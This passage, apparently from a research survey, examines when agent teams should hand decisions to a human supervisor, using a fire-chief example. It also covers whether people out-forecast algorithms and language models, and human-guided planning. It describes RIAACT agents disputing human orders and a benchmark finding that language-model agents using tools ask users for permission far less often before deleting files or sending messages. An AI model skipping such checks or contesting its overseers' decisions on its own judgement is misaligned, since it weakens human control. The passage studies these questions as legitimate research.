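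Now suppose the warehouse roof will collapse after six minutes. Any decision after that is worth nothing, and the team loses nothing more by waiting. The chief has a 77.7% chance of answering in time, so the answer is worth 8 × 0.777 = 6.21 on average. The wait for an answer or the collapse lasts 3.11 minutes on average and loses the team 1.55. Asking the chief therefore yields about 4.66, less than the agents would get by deciding alone.

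But the agents can ask the chief and, if they have no answer by minute 6, decide for themselves just before the roof collapses. This happens in 22.3% of cases, and they then get 5 instead of nothing. That adds 1.12 and brings the total to about 5.78.

| Strategy | No deadline | Nothing counts after minute 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents decide at once | 5 | 5 |
| Ask the chief and wait | 6 | 4.66 |
| Ask the chief, agents decide at minute 6 | 5.78 | 5.78 |

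If the agents take the decision back at minute T, the result is 6 − e^(−T/4). This is 5.39 at minute 2 and keeps rising until the deadline at minute 6, so the agents do best by waiting until then. Acting at minute 5 to leave a safety margin would lower the result by only 0.06.

The agents might also be able to gain time. Suppose that at minute 6, with no answer from the chief, another crew could cool the roof and delay its collapse by four minutes. Deciding immediately is worth 5 from that point on, and waiting up to four more minutes is worth about 5.63. The team should call in the other crew if the loss from doing so is less than 0.63.

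### No strategy wins everywhere

Scerri and colleagues proved that no single strategy is best for every combination of quality, response time and harm from waiting. In their meeting example, the benefit of asking first depended on the situation. For an active participant in a small meeting who was still in the office, letting the Friday decide alone scored 14.8, while asking first and then taking the decision back scored 41.9. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, because they assumed that the harm from keeping colleagues waiting grows faster and faster. For a passive participant in a large meeting who was away from the department, asking first and letting the Friday decide alone both scored 14.6.

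Across randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When waiting did little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable decision-maker and leave it there. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, it was usually best to give that decision-maker a brief chance to decide and then let the agent act.

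The Fridays' plans also had them ask the user most often when rescheduling a meeting would be moderately disruptive, because that was mainly when the user's judgement was worth the interruption. If rescheduling caused little disruption, a mistake did little harm, so a Friday could act alone. If it was very disruptive, a Friday could safely decide on its own to leave the meeting where it was.

### Letting agents dispute an order

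In the 2002 model, a decision is settled once a person answers. That makes sense when the question is whether the person will make it to a meeting, but a fire chief can be wrong. Earlier experiments with simulated fires had found that human advice sometimes made a team's results worse. In 2008, *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe) gave agents a way to object before carrying out an order.

Each decision in Schurr and colleagues' system is in one of seven states. Two show whether the agents or the human has control, four show which side has decided and whether the other agrees, and the last marks the task as finished. Four actions move a decision between states: transferring control, deciding, resolving a dispute and executing the decision. The agents dispute a human decision when they expect it to make the team's result substantially worse, and accept it if they lack the information to judge.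 Schurr and colleagues modelled how long a dispute would take to settle, but left open how the two sides would settle it.

The system then computes a policy, which gives the best action for each state and amount of time left. In one test case, agents took half a second to decide on average and the human took three seconds. Under the resulting policy, agents in control hand the decision to the human if more than 3.9 seconds remain before the deadline. A human in control keeps the decision if more than 3.6 seconds remain and otherwise passes it to the agents. If the human disputes a decision by the agents, the two sides try to settle it only if at least 14.8 seconds remain, because settling takes nine seconds on average.

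Schurr and colleagues also tried the method in a simulated city with six fire engines. Each trial began just after the human gave an order that the agents disputed, 8.7 seconds before the fires would spread out of control. Averaged over 50 runs, RIAACT saved more buildings than teams that always accepted or always rejected the disputed order. The advantage shrank as disputes took longer to settle. It was smallest when settling took about 12 seconds, which left roughly a one in twenty chance of finishing before the deadline, but it was still statistically significant (p = 0.016).

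Schurr and colleagues used a program to simulate the human in these runs and set the quality of its decisions in advance. They assumed that human decisions would save 6.75 of 10 buildings on average and the agents' decisions 5.5. (They list 7.5 buildings for human decisions that the agents dispute and 6 for those the agents accept. These two figures may be reversed, since they also say that settling a dispute raises the reward, but the average is the same either way.) They also assumed that half of the agents' objections would be useful. If nearly all were useful, rejecting every disputed order might do just as well. The experiment is good evidence that a team gains from being able to argue with a supervisor who is often right and often wrong, but it is not evidence that real supervisors decide better than agents, because it assumed that they do.

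### Where the quality figures come from

The same objection applies to the whole approach. The model can't recommend anything until someone supplies the answer to the disputed question, whether people make better coordination decisions. In the worked example, the recommendation depends on valuing the chief's decisions at 8. If they are worth only 7, asking and waiting without a deadline does no better than letting the agents decide. If they are worth 6, agents who follow the recommended strategy with the six-minute deadline get 4.22, but would get 5 by ignoring the chief.

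Scerri and colleagues assumed that any user who answered would be correct. That is reasonable when the question is about the user's own plans, but much less so when it is about a fire. In their random groups, the agent also always had the lowest decision quality. Wang, Liu and Wang make the same assumption about human answers in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which models several agents that share one person. They tested errors in other inputs, such as how often the person is available. On average, these errors raised their policy's cost from 0.10% above the best possible to at most 0.74% above it, although the worst single case was about 10% above. They did not test wrong answers from the person.

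A defender of the model can reply that its conditional conclusions are still useful. In the worked example, an engineer who has measured the loss from waiting and the response time can calculate that the chief must be better by at least 2 points for asking to be worthwhile. If nobody believes the gap is that large, the team can stop asking without testing the chief's judgement.

A more ambitious reply is to estimate the figures from data. In learning to defer, a program learns from past cases when to hand a decision to an expert. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rule that an agent should defer when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. If the agents are only 50% sure which way a fire will spread and the chief would do no better, asking wastes time. Asking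 may be worth the delay even when they are 80% sure, if the chief is nearly always right.

Some learned rules, however, do not measure how good the expert's answers are. *PACT* (2026) includes a robot assistant that asks a person when its estimated probability that a question is needed exceeds the harm of an interruption divided by the harm of a mistake. If a mistake is ten times as bad as an interruption, the robot asks whenever that probability is above 10%. Its training penalises it for asking and for mistakes it makes without asking, but not for bad answers from the person.

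To estimate a supervisor's quality properly, we need records of how that supervisor's decisions turned out, compared with what the agents would have done. Such records are hard to get for coordination decisions because nobody sees the result of the plan the team rejected. Each supervisor should also be assessed separately. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, for example, a single average for all the judges would have hidden the few worth consulting.

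### Work that doesn't divide into decisions

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) doubt that a team's work divides neatly enough for this method. They argue that adjustable autonomy relies on a ten-level scale of automation, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 from a study of remotely operated underwater robots. The scale runs from the human doing everything at level 1 to the computer acting on its own at level 10. Its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole teams of people and machines. Johnson and colleagues point out that most of a team's work happens at the same time and each part affects the others, so automating one part changes what everyone else has to do.

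One of their examples is a computer that starts selecting actions without waiting for a request. The person no longer sees the options and is less able to direct the computer afterwards, even though the increase in autonomy looks small. Similarly, if the agents handle the school and the refinery alone for an hour, the fire chief may lose track of where the engines are. The chief's decision about the warehouse might then be worth 6.5 instead of 8, and asking without a deadline would yield 4.5 instead of 6. Because the value of asking depends on who made the earlier decisions, scoring each decision in isolation gives the wrong answer.

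Johnson and colleagues add that good teams depend on small acts of help that are not decisions, such as mentioning that a job is running late or that it has started to rain. They propose an alternative called coactive design, in which designers work out what people and machines need from each other throughout a task. For example, a person who has to approve an action may need the computer's reasons and its level of confidence.

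The Fridays provide some support for this objection. Some users started arriving at meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting, so the agents had changed the behaviour they were trying to predict. Even so, the system monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and the Fridays never repeated their serious early mistakes after switching to the new method. Treating decisions separately can evidently work when they are only weakly linked, as meetings usually are, but it is harder when fires compete for the same fire engines.

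Scerri and colleagues acknowledged that their model covered only a single, isolated decision, and that giving a user many decisions at once makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely. Suppose the team in the worked example faces two identical decisions at the same time, with no deadline. Agents that considered each decision separately would ask the chief about both. If the chief deals with them one after the other, the first is still worth 6, but the second waits 8 minutes on average, so it is worth only 8 − 4 = 4. The total is 10, the same as if the agents made both decisions themselves. The best plan is to ask the chief about one and let the agents make the other, for a total of 11.

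Wang and colleagues studied larger versions of this problem. In their model, each agent lacks a piece of information. It can search old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the missing information. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Wang and colleagues proved that scoring each task separately can't always identify the right question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer without help. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should help A's agent first. If a third task needs an answer that only the person can give, the person should help B's agent first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task.

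This result partly supports Johnson and colleagues' objection, but it also suggests a remedy. For each pair of tasks, Wang and colleagues calculate the extra cost of sharing one person rather than having one each. On 864 simulated cases, a policy using these figures cost an average of 0.07% more than the best possible policy. It cost 18% to 31% less than three simple rules, including always asking.

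They also tested the policy on choosing suppliers, using agents whose choices come from a large language model. A script that always gave the true answer stood in for the person. When searching was expensive, taking the other agents' needs into account made no difference if the person was always available, but saved 11% on average if the person was rarely available. That average comes from only ten cases, and the saving varied widely among them.

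Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other useful work should sometimes ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. In the worked example, the penalty of 0.5 for each minute of waiting is easiest to justify if the engines are standing idle. If they can keep fighting the fire while the chief thinks, the penalty is smaller and asking is the better choice more often.

These prices reflect only competition for the person's attention. In Wang and colleagues' model, buying one item doesn't affect whether another purchase is a good choice, and the person's answers are just as good after an hour away. In a fire, sending an engine to the refinery makes it unavailable to the school, and a chief who hasn't followed the mission may choose badly. The model would need to include both effects to answer Johnson and colleagues fully.

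### Current agents and the decision to ask

Mirsky and colleagues suggest using transfer-of-control strategies in today's agents, with models that account for an agent's permissions and whether its actions can be undone. Reversibility affects both whether and when an agent should ask a human. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, deferring is most valuable before an agent commits, and may become less valuable as side effects build up. If the agents consult the chief only after pulling two engines away from the school, the chief has fewer good options.

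*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) treats taking over as one of several choices. It starts from a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The supervisor could take control, check the agent's later claims more carefully, or let it continue. The paper's model covers how much checking is worthwhile and when to give control back. It also allows for mistakes while the person is in charge, because the agent's suggestions still enter the work.

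*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future losses under human and autonomous control, taking into account the person's tendency to override the robot. The more likely the person is to step in anyway, the smaller the advantage needed to justify a handover. Once the person has control, the robot can take it back only if both agree. Under that rule, a chief who stays silent in the worked example would keep the decision past minute 6, and the team would get 4.66 instead of 5.78.

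Agents also have to apply such strategies while they work. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested ten language models on when to check with a user before actions such as deleting files or sending messages. Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But three of the models were also tested with explicit rules, and they followed those rules almost perfectly. This favours giving agents a written threshold for asking rather than relying on their own judgement. The main scenarios concerned a single user's permission, and the reference answers came from three annotators, so the benchmark does not measure whether asking would have led to better decisions.

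## Whether people foresee changes in the situation better than agents

To decide whether two engines should keep waiting for a third at the refinery, the fire chief has to estimate when the school fire will be out. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe expected people to be far better than agents at such estimates. This is one of the easier claims about supervisors to check, because a person can write down an estimate in advance and researchers can compare it with what happens.

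The testable claim is that people predict changes in tasks, failures and free capacity more accurately than agents do when both have the same information. The information must be the same because a supervisor who forecasts better only after hearing about a burst water main, which the agents don't know about, has not shown better judgement.

Researchers rarely ask the supervisors of agent teams to record forecasts. The closest evidence comes from business planners who adjust computer-generated forecasts, and from contests between human forecasters and language models.

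### What a rule without a forecast leaves out

Many coordination heuristics treat current conditions as if they will last. Under the basic token rule, an engine at the school counts as busy even if it will be free in two minutes. A refinery fire that currently needs three engines gets three tokens, even if it will need five by the time the third engine arrives.

Such a rule is easy to beat when the situation is changing steadily. Suppose the refinery fire covers 100 square metres and is growing by 10 a minute, and the third engine is 12 minutes away. Under a no-change forecast, the fire will still cover 100 square metres when the engine arrives. The chief guesses 180, and the fire actually covers 250. The chief is off by 70 and the no-change forecast by 150, but a program that extended the trend would have forecast 220 and been off by 30. A chief who beats a rule that assumes no change shows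 that the team needs a forecast, which could come from a person or a program.

### Planners who change computed forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods face a similar choice thousands of times a month. Software forecasts demand for each product from its past sales, and planners then change some of the forecasts, perhaps because they know about a coming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

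A change improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and by less than twice the amount needed. If the software forecasts 100 and sales come to 120, any figure between 100 and 140 is an improvement. A cautious change in the right direction is therefore safe, but any change in the wrong direction makes the forecast worse. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, reports that 34% of upward changes and 28% of downward changes at the three manufacturers went the wrong way. The larger half of the upward changes went the right way 74% of the time, but the smaller half did so only 55% of the time, little better than chance.

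The same paper gives the average size of the errors as a percentage of actual sales. The no-change forecast sets the next period's sales equal to the last period's.

| Planners' change | Computed forecast | After the change | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
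| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |

These averages exaggerate the harm from upward changes. A forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. The manufacturers' upward changes slightly reduced the median error, from 20.2% to 17.6%. But the number of changes in the wrong direction, which doesn't depend on how error is measured, also suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

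The forecasts by the retailer's planners are poor evidence about foresight. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, explain that the planners were often estimating how much stock would keep the shelves from running empty, which is deliberately higher than the most likely demand. But the retailer's software was also less accurate than assuming no change, so a planner could have improved on it by copying last week's sales.

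Fildes and Goodwin report that the planners' changes at the three manufacturers produced an average gain of 3.6 percentage points. They add that the gain would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes, but that figure seems to be an average over the downward changes alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the gain would have been about 9 points, still more than double the actual gain.

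### Information or judgement

In their meetings, the planners considered promotion plans, weather forecasts and news about customers, while the software used only past sales. Some or all of the 3.6-point gain may have come from this extra information, so the gain is not a fair measure of human foresight.

Fildes and colleagues found that the planners did worse with information that was also available to the software. Their errors were partly predictable from past sales and their own earlier errors, so a formula that weighted those figures better could have improved on their final forecasts. Fildes and colleagues also review laboratory studies in which people changed forecasts without extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept doing this even when a display showed that the changes were making their forecasts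 worse and costing them money. Changes tended to help when people had reliable news of an event that the software did not take into account.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a later analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, is less favourable to planners. Planners' changes to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. There was little evidence that planners made good use of relevant facts the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

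Studies of overrides also show mixed results. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants' overrides of a data-driven decision tool reduced profit by 5.77%. The overrides raised profit on products whose sales were still growing but lowered it on mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that newer products have shorter sales records, so the tool has less data and the merchants' knowledge is more useful. If so, a fire chief's judgment would add more after an earthquake than on a routine day. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the few judges who beat the algorithm probably also did so by using facts it didn't have.

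A hospital study comes closer to the question of how long a fire crew will take. *Can statisticians beat surgeons at the planning of operations?* (2013) compared surgeons' estimates of how long operations would last with those of statistical models that used only information available at planning time. The models were often more accurate, even though a surgeon presumably knew at least as much about the patient. The surgeons' estimates may still have contained useful information, so a hospital might do best to use them as an input to the model.

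People can also catch mistakes that take no foresight to see. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions pricing software that put a $23 million price on a textbook, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny. Stopping errors like these helps the team, but it is weak evidence that the supervisor can tell how long a fire will burn.

How a team asks for an estimate may matter as much as whom it asks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for facts the algorithm lacks, because people are inconsistent when they work through data it has already used. Experiments with students and online workers supported this method. Agents using it would ask the chief, "How many minutes should we add for anything we don't know about?" rather than "How long will the school fire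 last?"

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Suppose the agents forecast 10 more minutes at the school, the chief thinks 20, and the chief always settles on 15. That is probably too low if the chief knows about the burst main, but a chief with no special knowledge has no good reason to move from 10.

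Sales planning differs from firefighting in ways that could favour the chief. A planner sees figures once a week or once a month, while a chief can watch the smoke and find out within the hour whether a guess was right. But planners have time to discuss their forecasts, and the chief may not. The software in the 2009 study was also simple by current standards, so a chief would find it harder to predict changes better than modern agents do.

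### Human forecasters against language models

Recent forecasting contests come closer to giving people and AI systems the same information. The questions concern public events, such as elections or economic figures, and both can look up the news. The AI systems are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests.

In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of language models on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The median member of the public had already fallen behind the best models,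 dropping from second place to 22nd over the previous year, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the test could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so chance could easily explain the remaining difference. On questions taken from prediction markets, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

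Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same limitation. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the people and the AI systems answered different questions, and that the people worked under severe time pressure.

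The market questions also have a no-change problem, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether anyone did better than copying that price. None of the 527 human and AI forecasters that ForecastBench had evaluated by 11 August clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Parity between people and AI systems on these questions may therefore mean only that both are about as good as the market.

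Live contests avoid the objection about old forecasts. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Metaculus, a forecasting platform, also runs a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest scores. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

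| Round | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, so it is almost no evidence that either team was better. Human professionals still took the top four individual places and held six of the top ten, down from nine in the previous round. Choosing the right bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

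Supervisors usually aren't professional forecasters. If the best systems forecast as well as the professionals and better than the general public, a typical supervisor probably has no advantage in general forecasting skill over a team with access to such a system. A fire chief knows much more about fires than the average person, but these contests did not test that kind of specialist knowledge.

The systems succeed partly because they can do research quickly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that people often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do. A language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. That is fast enough for forecasting an election, but too slow when a fire engine is waiting at a refinery. In an emergency, the team would have to use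 a quicker forecast or prepare one before the fires started.

Coordination also depends on a type of forecast that has been harder for AI systems. The chief needs to know what will happen at the school if an engine leaves for the refinery and if it stays. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes a test about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. They would not guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. This weakness is the best remaining reason to think a supervisor might foresee a decision's effects better than the agents, although nobody has shown that supervisors are good at such forecasts either.

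### What each flagged decision needs someone to foresee

When no engine will take the third place at the refinery, someone has to estimate when one will come free. If the department has records of how long similar jobs lasted, the hospital study suggests starting with a statistical estimate and asking the chief only about facts missing from the records. The chief may be too optimistic about the school fire, as the planners were about their own work, and keep two engines waiting too long.

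A better estimate may not change the decision. Suppose waiting is worthwhile only if the third engine comes within 10 minutes. If it comes in 6, and the chief predicts 7 while the agents predict 3, the chief is more accurate but both would wait. If it comes in 11, and the chief predicts 12 while the agents predict 9, both errors are small but only the chief correctly decides not to wait. Foresight matters most when the outcome is close to the point at which the best decision changes.

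Positioning an idle fire engine well requires predicting where the next fire will start. In a city with years of fire records, software should do this better than people because it can calculate how often fires have started in each area. After an earthquake, those records are less useful, and a fire chief who knows which streets have damaged gas pipes may predict better. Marking those streets on the agents' map would give them much of the chief's advantage.

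When a plan is taking too long, the chief must compare what is likely to happen if the crew carries on with what is likely to happen if it gets help or leaves. AI systems were weakest at this kind of forecast, so the chief's judgement may count for more. The chief may also know why the job is taking so long, and a specific reason could justify a large change to the agents' estimate. A vague feeling that the fire looks nearly out is more like the small adjustments that often made sales forecasts worse.

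To test this directly, researchers would ask the chief and the agents for the same estimates each time the team flags a decision, before either learns what the other expects. Depending on the decision, both would estimate how many minutes until a suitable engine comes free, the chance of a new fire in each district, or the chance that a crew will finish within 15 minutes with and without help. The researchers would record what each side knew, what each would have decided, and what then happened. They would score both sides' estimates along with a no-change forecast and a simple trend forecast.

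To separate the effect of information from that of judgement, the agents should forecast twice, the second time with every fact the chief had. If their average error is 8 minutes at first and 5 minutes with the chief's facts, and the chief's own average error is 4 minutes, then information accounts for 3 minutes of the chief's advantage and judgement for 1. If the agents' second error is 4 minutes or less, the claim that people foresee changes better than agents fails for that kind of decision.

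In a real fire, the researchers can score only the forecast for the action the team took. In a simulator, they can run the same fire many times from the moment of the flag, with and without the extra engine, and score both forecasts.

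## Whether experience helps people plan for a team

Experience improves judgement in some kinds of work and only adds confidence in others, so a fire chief with 20 years in the job may or may not plan well for a team of agents. Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to distinguish the two kinds of work in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had looked for ways to make more use of expert intuition. They expected to disagree but agreed on most points.

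On their account, people develop reliable intuition under two conditions. The work must be regular enough that what a person can observe has a stable connection with what happens next. The person also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Luck can still play a part. A good poker player loses many hands, but better moves win more often.

Confidence is a poor sign that either condition holds. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. The assessments turned out to predict almost nothing about results at the training school, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

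### From fighting fires to supervising agents

In a 1986 study, Klein and two colleagues found that fire commanders usually thought of only one option. The researchers had expected them to choose between two. The commanders recognised the situation from more than a decade of fires and training, imagined carrying out the action that came to mind, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Otherwise, they changed the plan or moved on to the next idea. They could anticipate how flames would spread through a building, notice that a house was about to collapse, and judge when to call for more crews.

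Firefighting seems to meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since fire follows physical laws and a commander often sees the result of a decision within minutes. But researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their record of success. Their studies explain how good commanders decide, but don't show that a commander would make better decisions than a program.

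Supervising agents only partly meets the conditions. The chief's knowledge of fire still applies, but the chief also has to learn how the team will react to an order, and feedback on the team's reactions is much worse. If the chief moves an engine to the warehouse, the harm may appear at the school 20 minutes later, mixed with the effects of a dozen other decisions. Each time an engineer updates the software, some of what the chief has learned about the agents may also stop being true.

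The commanders' way of deciding also works better for handling one building than for coordinating a whole team. It is easier to imagine one crew going through a door than the chain of reassignments that follows when one of 20 engines moves.

People also apply their knowledge unevenly. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test. He built a formula for each clinician that weighted the scores as that clinician did. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Each formula drew only on its clinician's own judgments, but it applied the same weights to every patient.

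Goldberg's result suggests that a chief could use their experience to set a policy before the mission and leave the software to apply it consistently. Researchers tried something close to this in a set of field exercises for DARPA.

### The Coordinators field exercises

The exercises tested whether a team of people with software assistants could beat a similar team that had only radios. Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues built the software, which they describe in *Enabling Flexible Human Strategic Guidance for Multi-Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2010). Independent evaluators chose the scenarios and ran the exercises. Each team had eight people in the field and two commanders at a base. The assisted team's field members also carried tablet computers, each running a software agent.

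The teams responded to a mock disaster spread over several sites. They scored points by getting injured people to a hospital or working clinic before a deadline and by repairing gas, power and water stations, but there was never enough time to do everything. The field members included a specialist for each utility, a medical specialist and four people with mixed skills.

The rules made it hard to plan for one person at a time. Nobody could survey a site until someone had turned off its gas and power. Loading a critically injured person took two people, unless the medical specialist did it. A local substation counted as repaired only if the main station that fed it was also working, and a clinic could not open until every utility it relied on was back. Surveys could reveal new damage, injure the surveyor, or disable their vehicle, and some repairs failed.

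Planning programs of the time could not handle this problem. Maheswaran and colleagues tried several, and only two solved any version of it, and only after the researchers had removed the uncertainty and the deadlines. Neither could handle more than five sites. The researchers' own general-purpose system had beaten two rivals by wide margins in earlier simulated contests, but they soon decided it would not match the strategies people could devise in a few hours of discussion.

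They therefore had people write the strategy. The evaluators released most details of a scenario a day in advance, and the planners wrote an ordered list in which each entry had three parts:

- a subteam, such as the medical specialist and one of the people with mixed skills
- a task, usually the work at one site
- constraints on the task, such as taking two critically injured people each before anyone else, or doing only rescues once less than 10 minutes remain

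The strategy did not specify who would do what at a site or when. For each entry, one agent took charge of everyone who arrived. It worked out which skills the task still needed, released anyone it could spare to the next entry, and assigned actions to the rest. It ignored what was happening at other sites, assuming that the people who wrote the strategy had already dealt with the connections between sites. For repairs, the software simulated many random ways of dividing the work and chose one that minimized idle time. For rescues, it used simple rules about when to wait for a partner.

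In the exercises in Rome, New York, planners could write only a single list of sites for the whole team, with no constraints. The assisted team lost two of the three scenarios. Maheswaran and colleagues noticed that the radio team carried out its strategies less well than the software did but could use far more sophisticated ones. They added subteams and constraints to the language planners used, and the assisted team won all three scenarios in the next exercises, in Herndon, Virginia.

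Later simulations repeated the Herndon scenarios with weaker software and with other strategies. The full system's simulated scores were close to its field scores, so the comparisons are probably fairly reliable.

| Who or what set the strategy | Who or what chose the actions | Result in Herndon |
|---|---|---|
| The radio team | The radio team | Lost all three scenarios |
| The developers | The full software | Won all three |
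| The developers | Random choice of repairs, earliest deadline first for rescues (simulated) | Beat the radio team in scenarios 1 and 2 |
| A simple ranking of sites, after repairing one or two clinics (simulated) | The full software | Beat the radio team in 11 of 12 cases in scenarios 1 and 2 |

The full software scored 5.8%, 8.4% and 24.8% more than the simple rules in the three scenarios. The gap was largest in the third scenario, which put more emphasis on injured people. Under the simple rules, people did not wait for a partner, so they carried away the seriously injured while critically injured people, who were worth more points, ran out of time.

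For the ranked strategies, the researchers varied the number of clinics to repair (none, one or two) and the number of subteams (one, two or four). The subteams took turns picking the site with the most expected points. A program could produce such a strategy without human insight, so these runs are the experiment's closest equivalent to an agents-alone baseline. The developers' strategy scored well above all nine versions in every scenario. Maheswaran and colleagues attributed this mainly to the constraints. The ranked strategies had the team finish all the work at a site before leaving it. The developers told people to skip jobs that weren't worth the time, and to visit sites in rotation so that they reached the most urgent casualties first.

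This is good evidence that people can help by planning ahead, but weaker evidence that they plan better than software, because nobody tried to write a strong automatic strategy. Visiting sites in rotation is a rule that an engineer could add to the ranking. A program could also have tried thousands of strategies in a simulator like the researchers' one, which matched the field well.

The field results don't separate the effect of the strategy from that of the software, because the exercises had no agents-alone arm and the assisted team had tablets with GPS as well as its agents. There were also only three scenarios in Herndon. The developers wrote the strategies themselves after 18 months of work on the system, so they knew what the software would do with each instruction. They had experience of the game and the agents, but not necessarily of disasters. A fire chief would have experience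 of disasters but not of the software, and would have to learn to express that experience in a form the software could use. This is easier with language-model agents, which accept instructions in ordinary English.

### Steering a search for a better plan

A person can also work on a plan together with the program that produces it. In human-guided search, the computer displays its best plan so far, and the user changes parts of it by hand, tells the computer which parts to leave alone, and restarts the search. *Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with seven items to put in order. There are 5,040 possible orders, but a user who fixes one item in place and restricts the movement of two others leaves only 12 for the computer to search. Similarly, a fire chief could lock the crews at the school in place and have the software rearrange the rest.

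*Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) tested whether human guidance improves the results of tabu search. Tabu search tries every small change to a plan and makes the best one, even if that makes the plan worse. It temporarily forbids reversing recent changes so that it doesn't keep returning to the same plans. University students trained for two to four hours and then guided the search for 10 minutes at a time. One task was to plan a delivery route of limited length, and the other was to rearrange a diagram so that as few lines as possible crossed.

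On average, the computer alone needed 61 minutes to match 10 minutes of guided search on the delivery task, and 79 minutes on the diagrams. A few very good human results raise those averages, so they overstate the usual benefit of guidance. On the delivery task, guided search won 16 of 20 trials when the computer alone also had 10 minutes. When the computer alone had 20 minutes, each won 10, and when it had two and a half hours, it won 16. On the diagrams, guided search still won nine trials, lost nine and tied two against two and a half hours of the computer alone, although it lost by larger margins than it won by.

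In a second test, experienced users, including some of the researchers, tried to improve plans the computer had already spent five hours on. In half an hour they improved the average by 1% or less on each of three tasks. On two, this was slightly more than the computer gained in another 10 hours alone, and on the third, the diagrams, it was slightly less.

The users' methods suggest that people help by trying large changes that the computer is likely to miss. On the delivery task, a good move was to remove a whole cluster of distant customers at once and keep them out while the computer searched again. The computer was unlikely to find that move because removing just one or two of those customers barely shortened the route. Most such attempts failed to produce a new best plan, but the users could undo a failure and try again. A fire chief who pulled every engine out of a remote district would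 be making a similar move, but couldn't undo it if it failed.

Practice helped more on some tasks than on others. Students took longer to learn to guide the diagram task but seemed to master it more fully. In a simplified protein-folding task, users found it hard to guide the search at all, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive.
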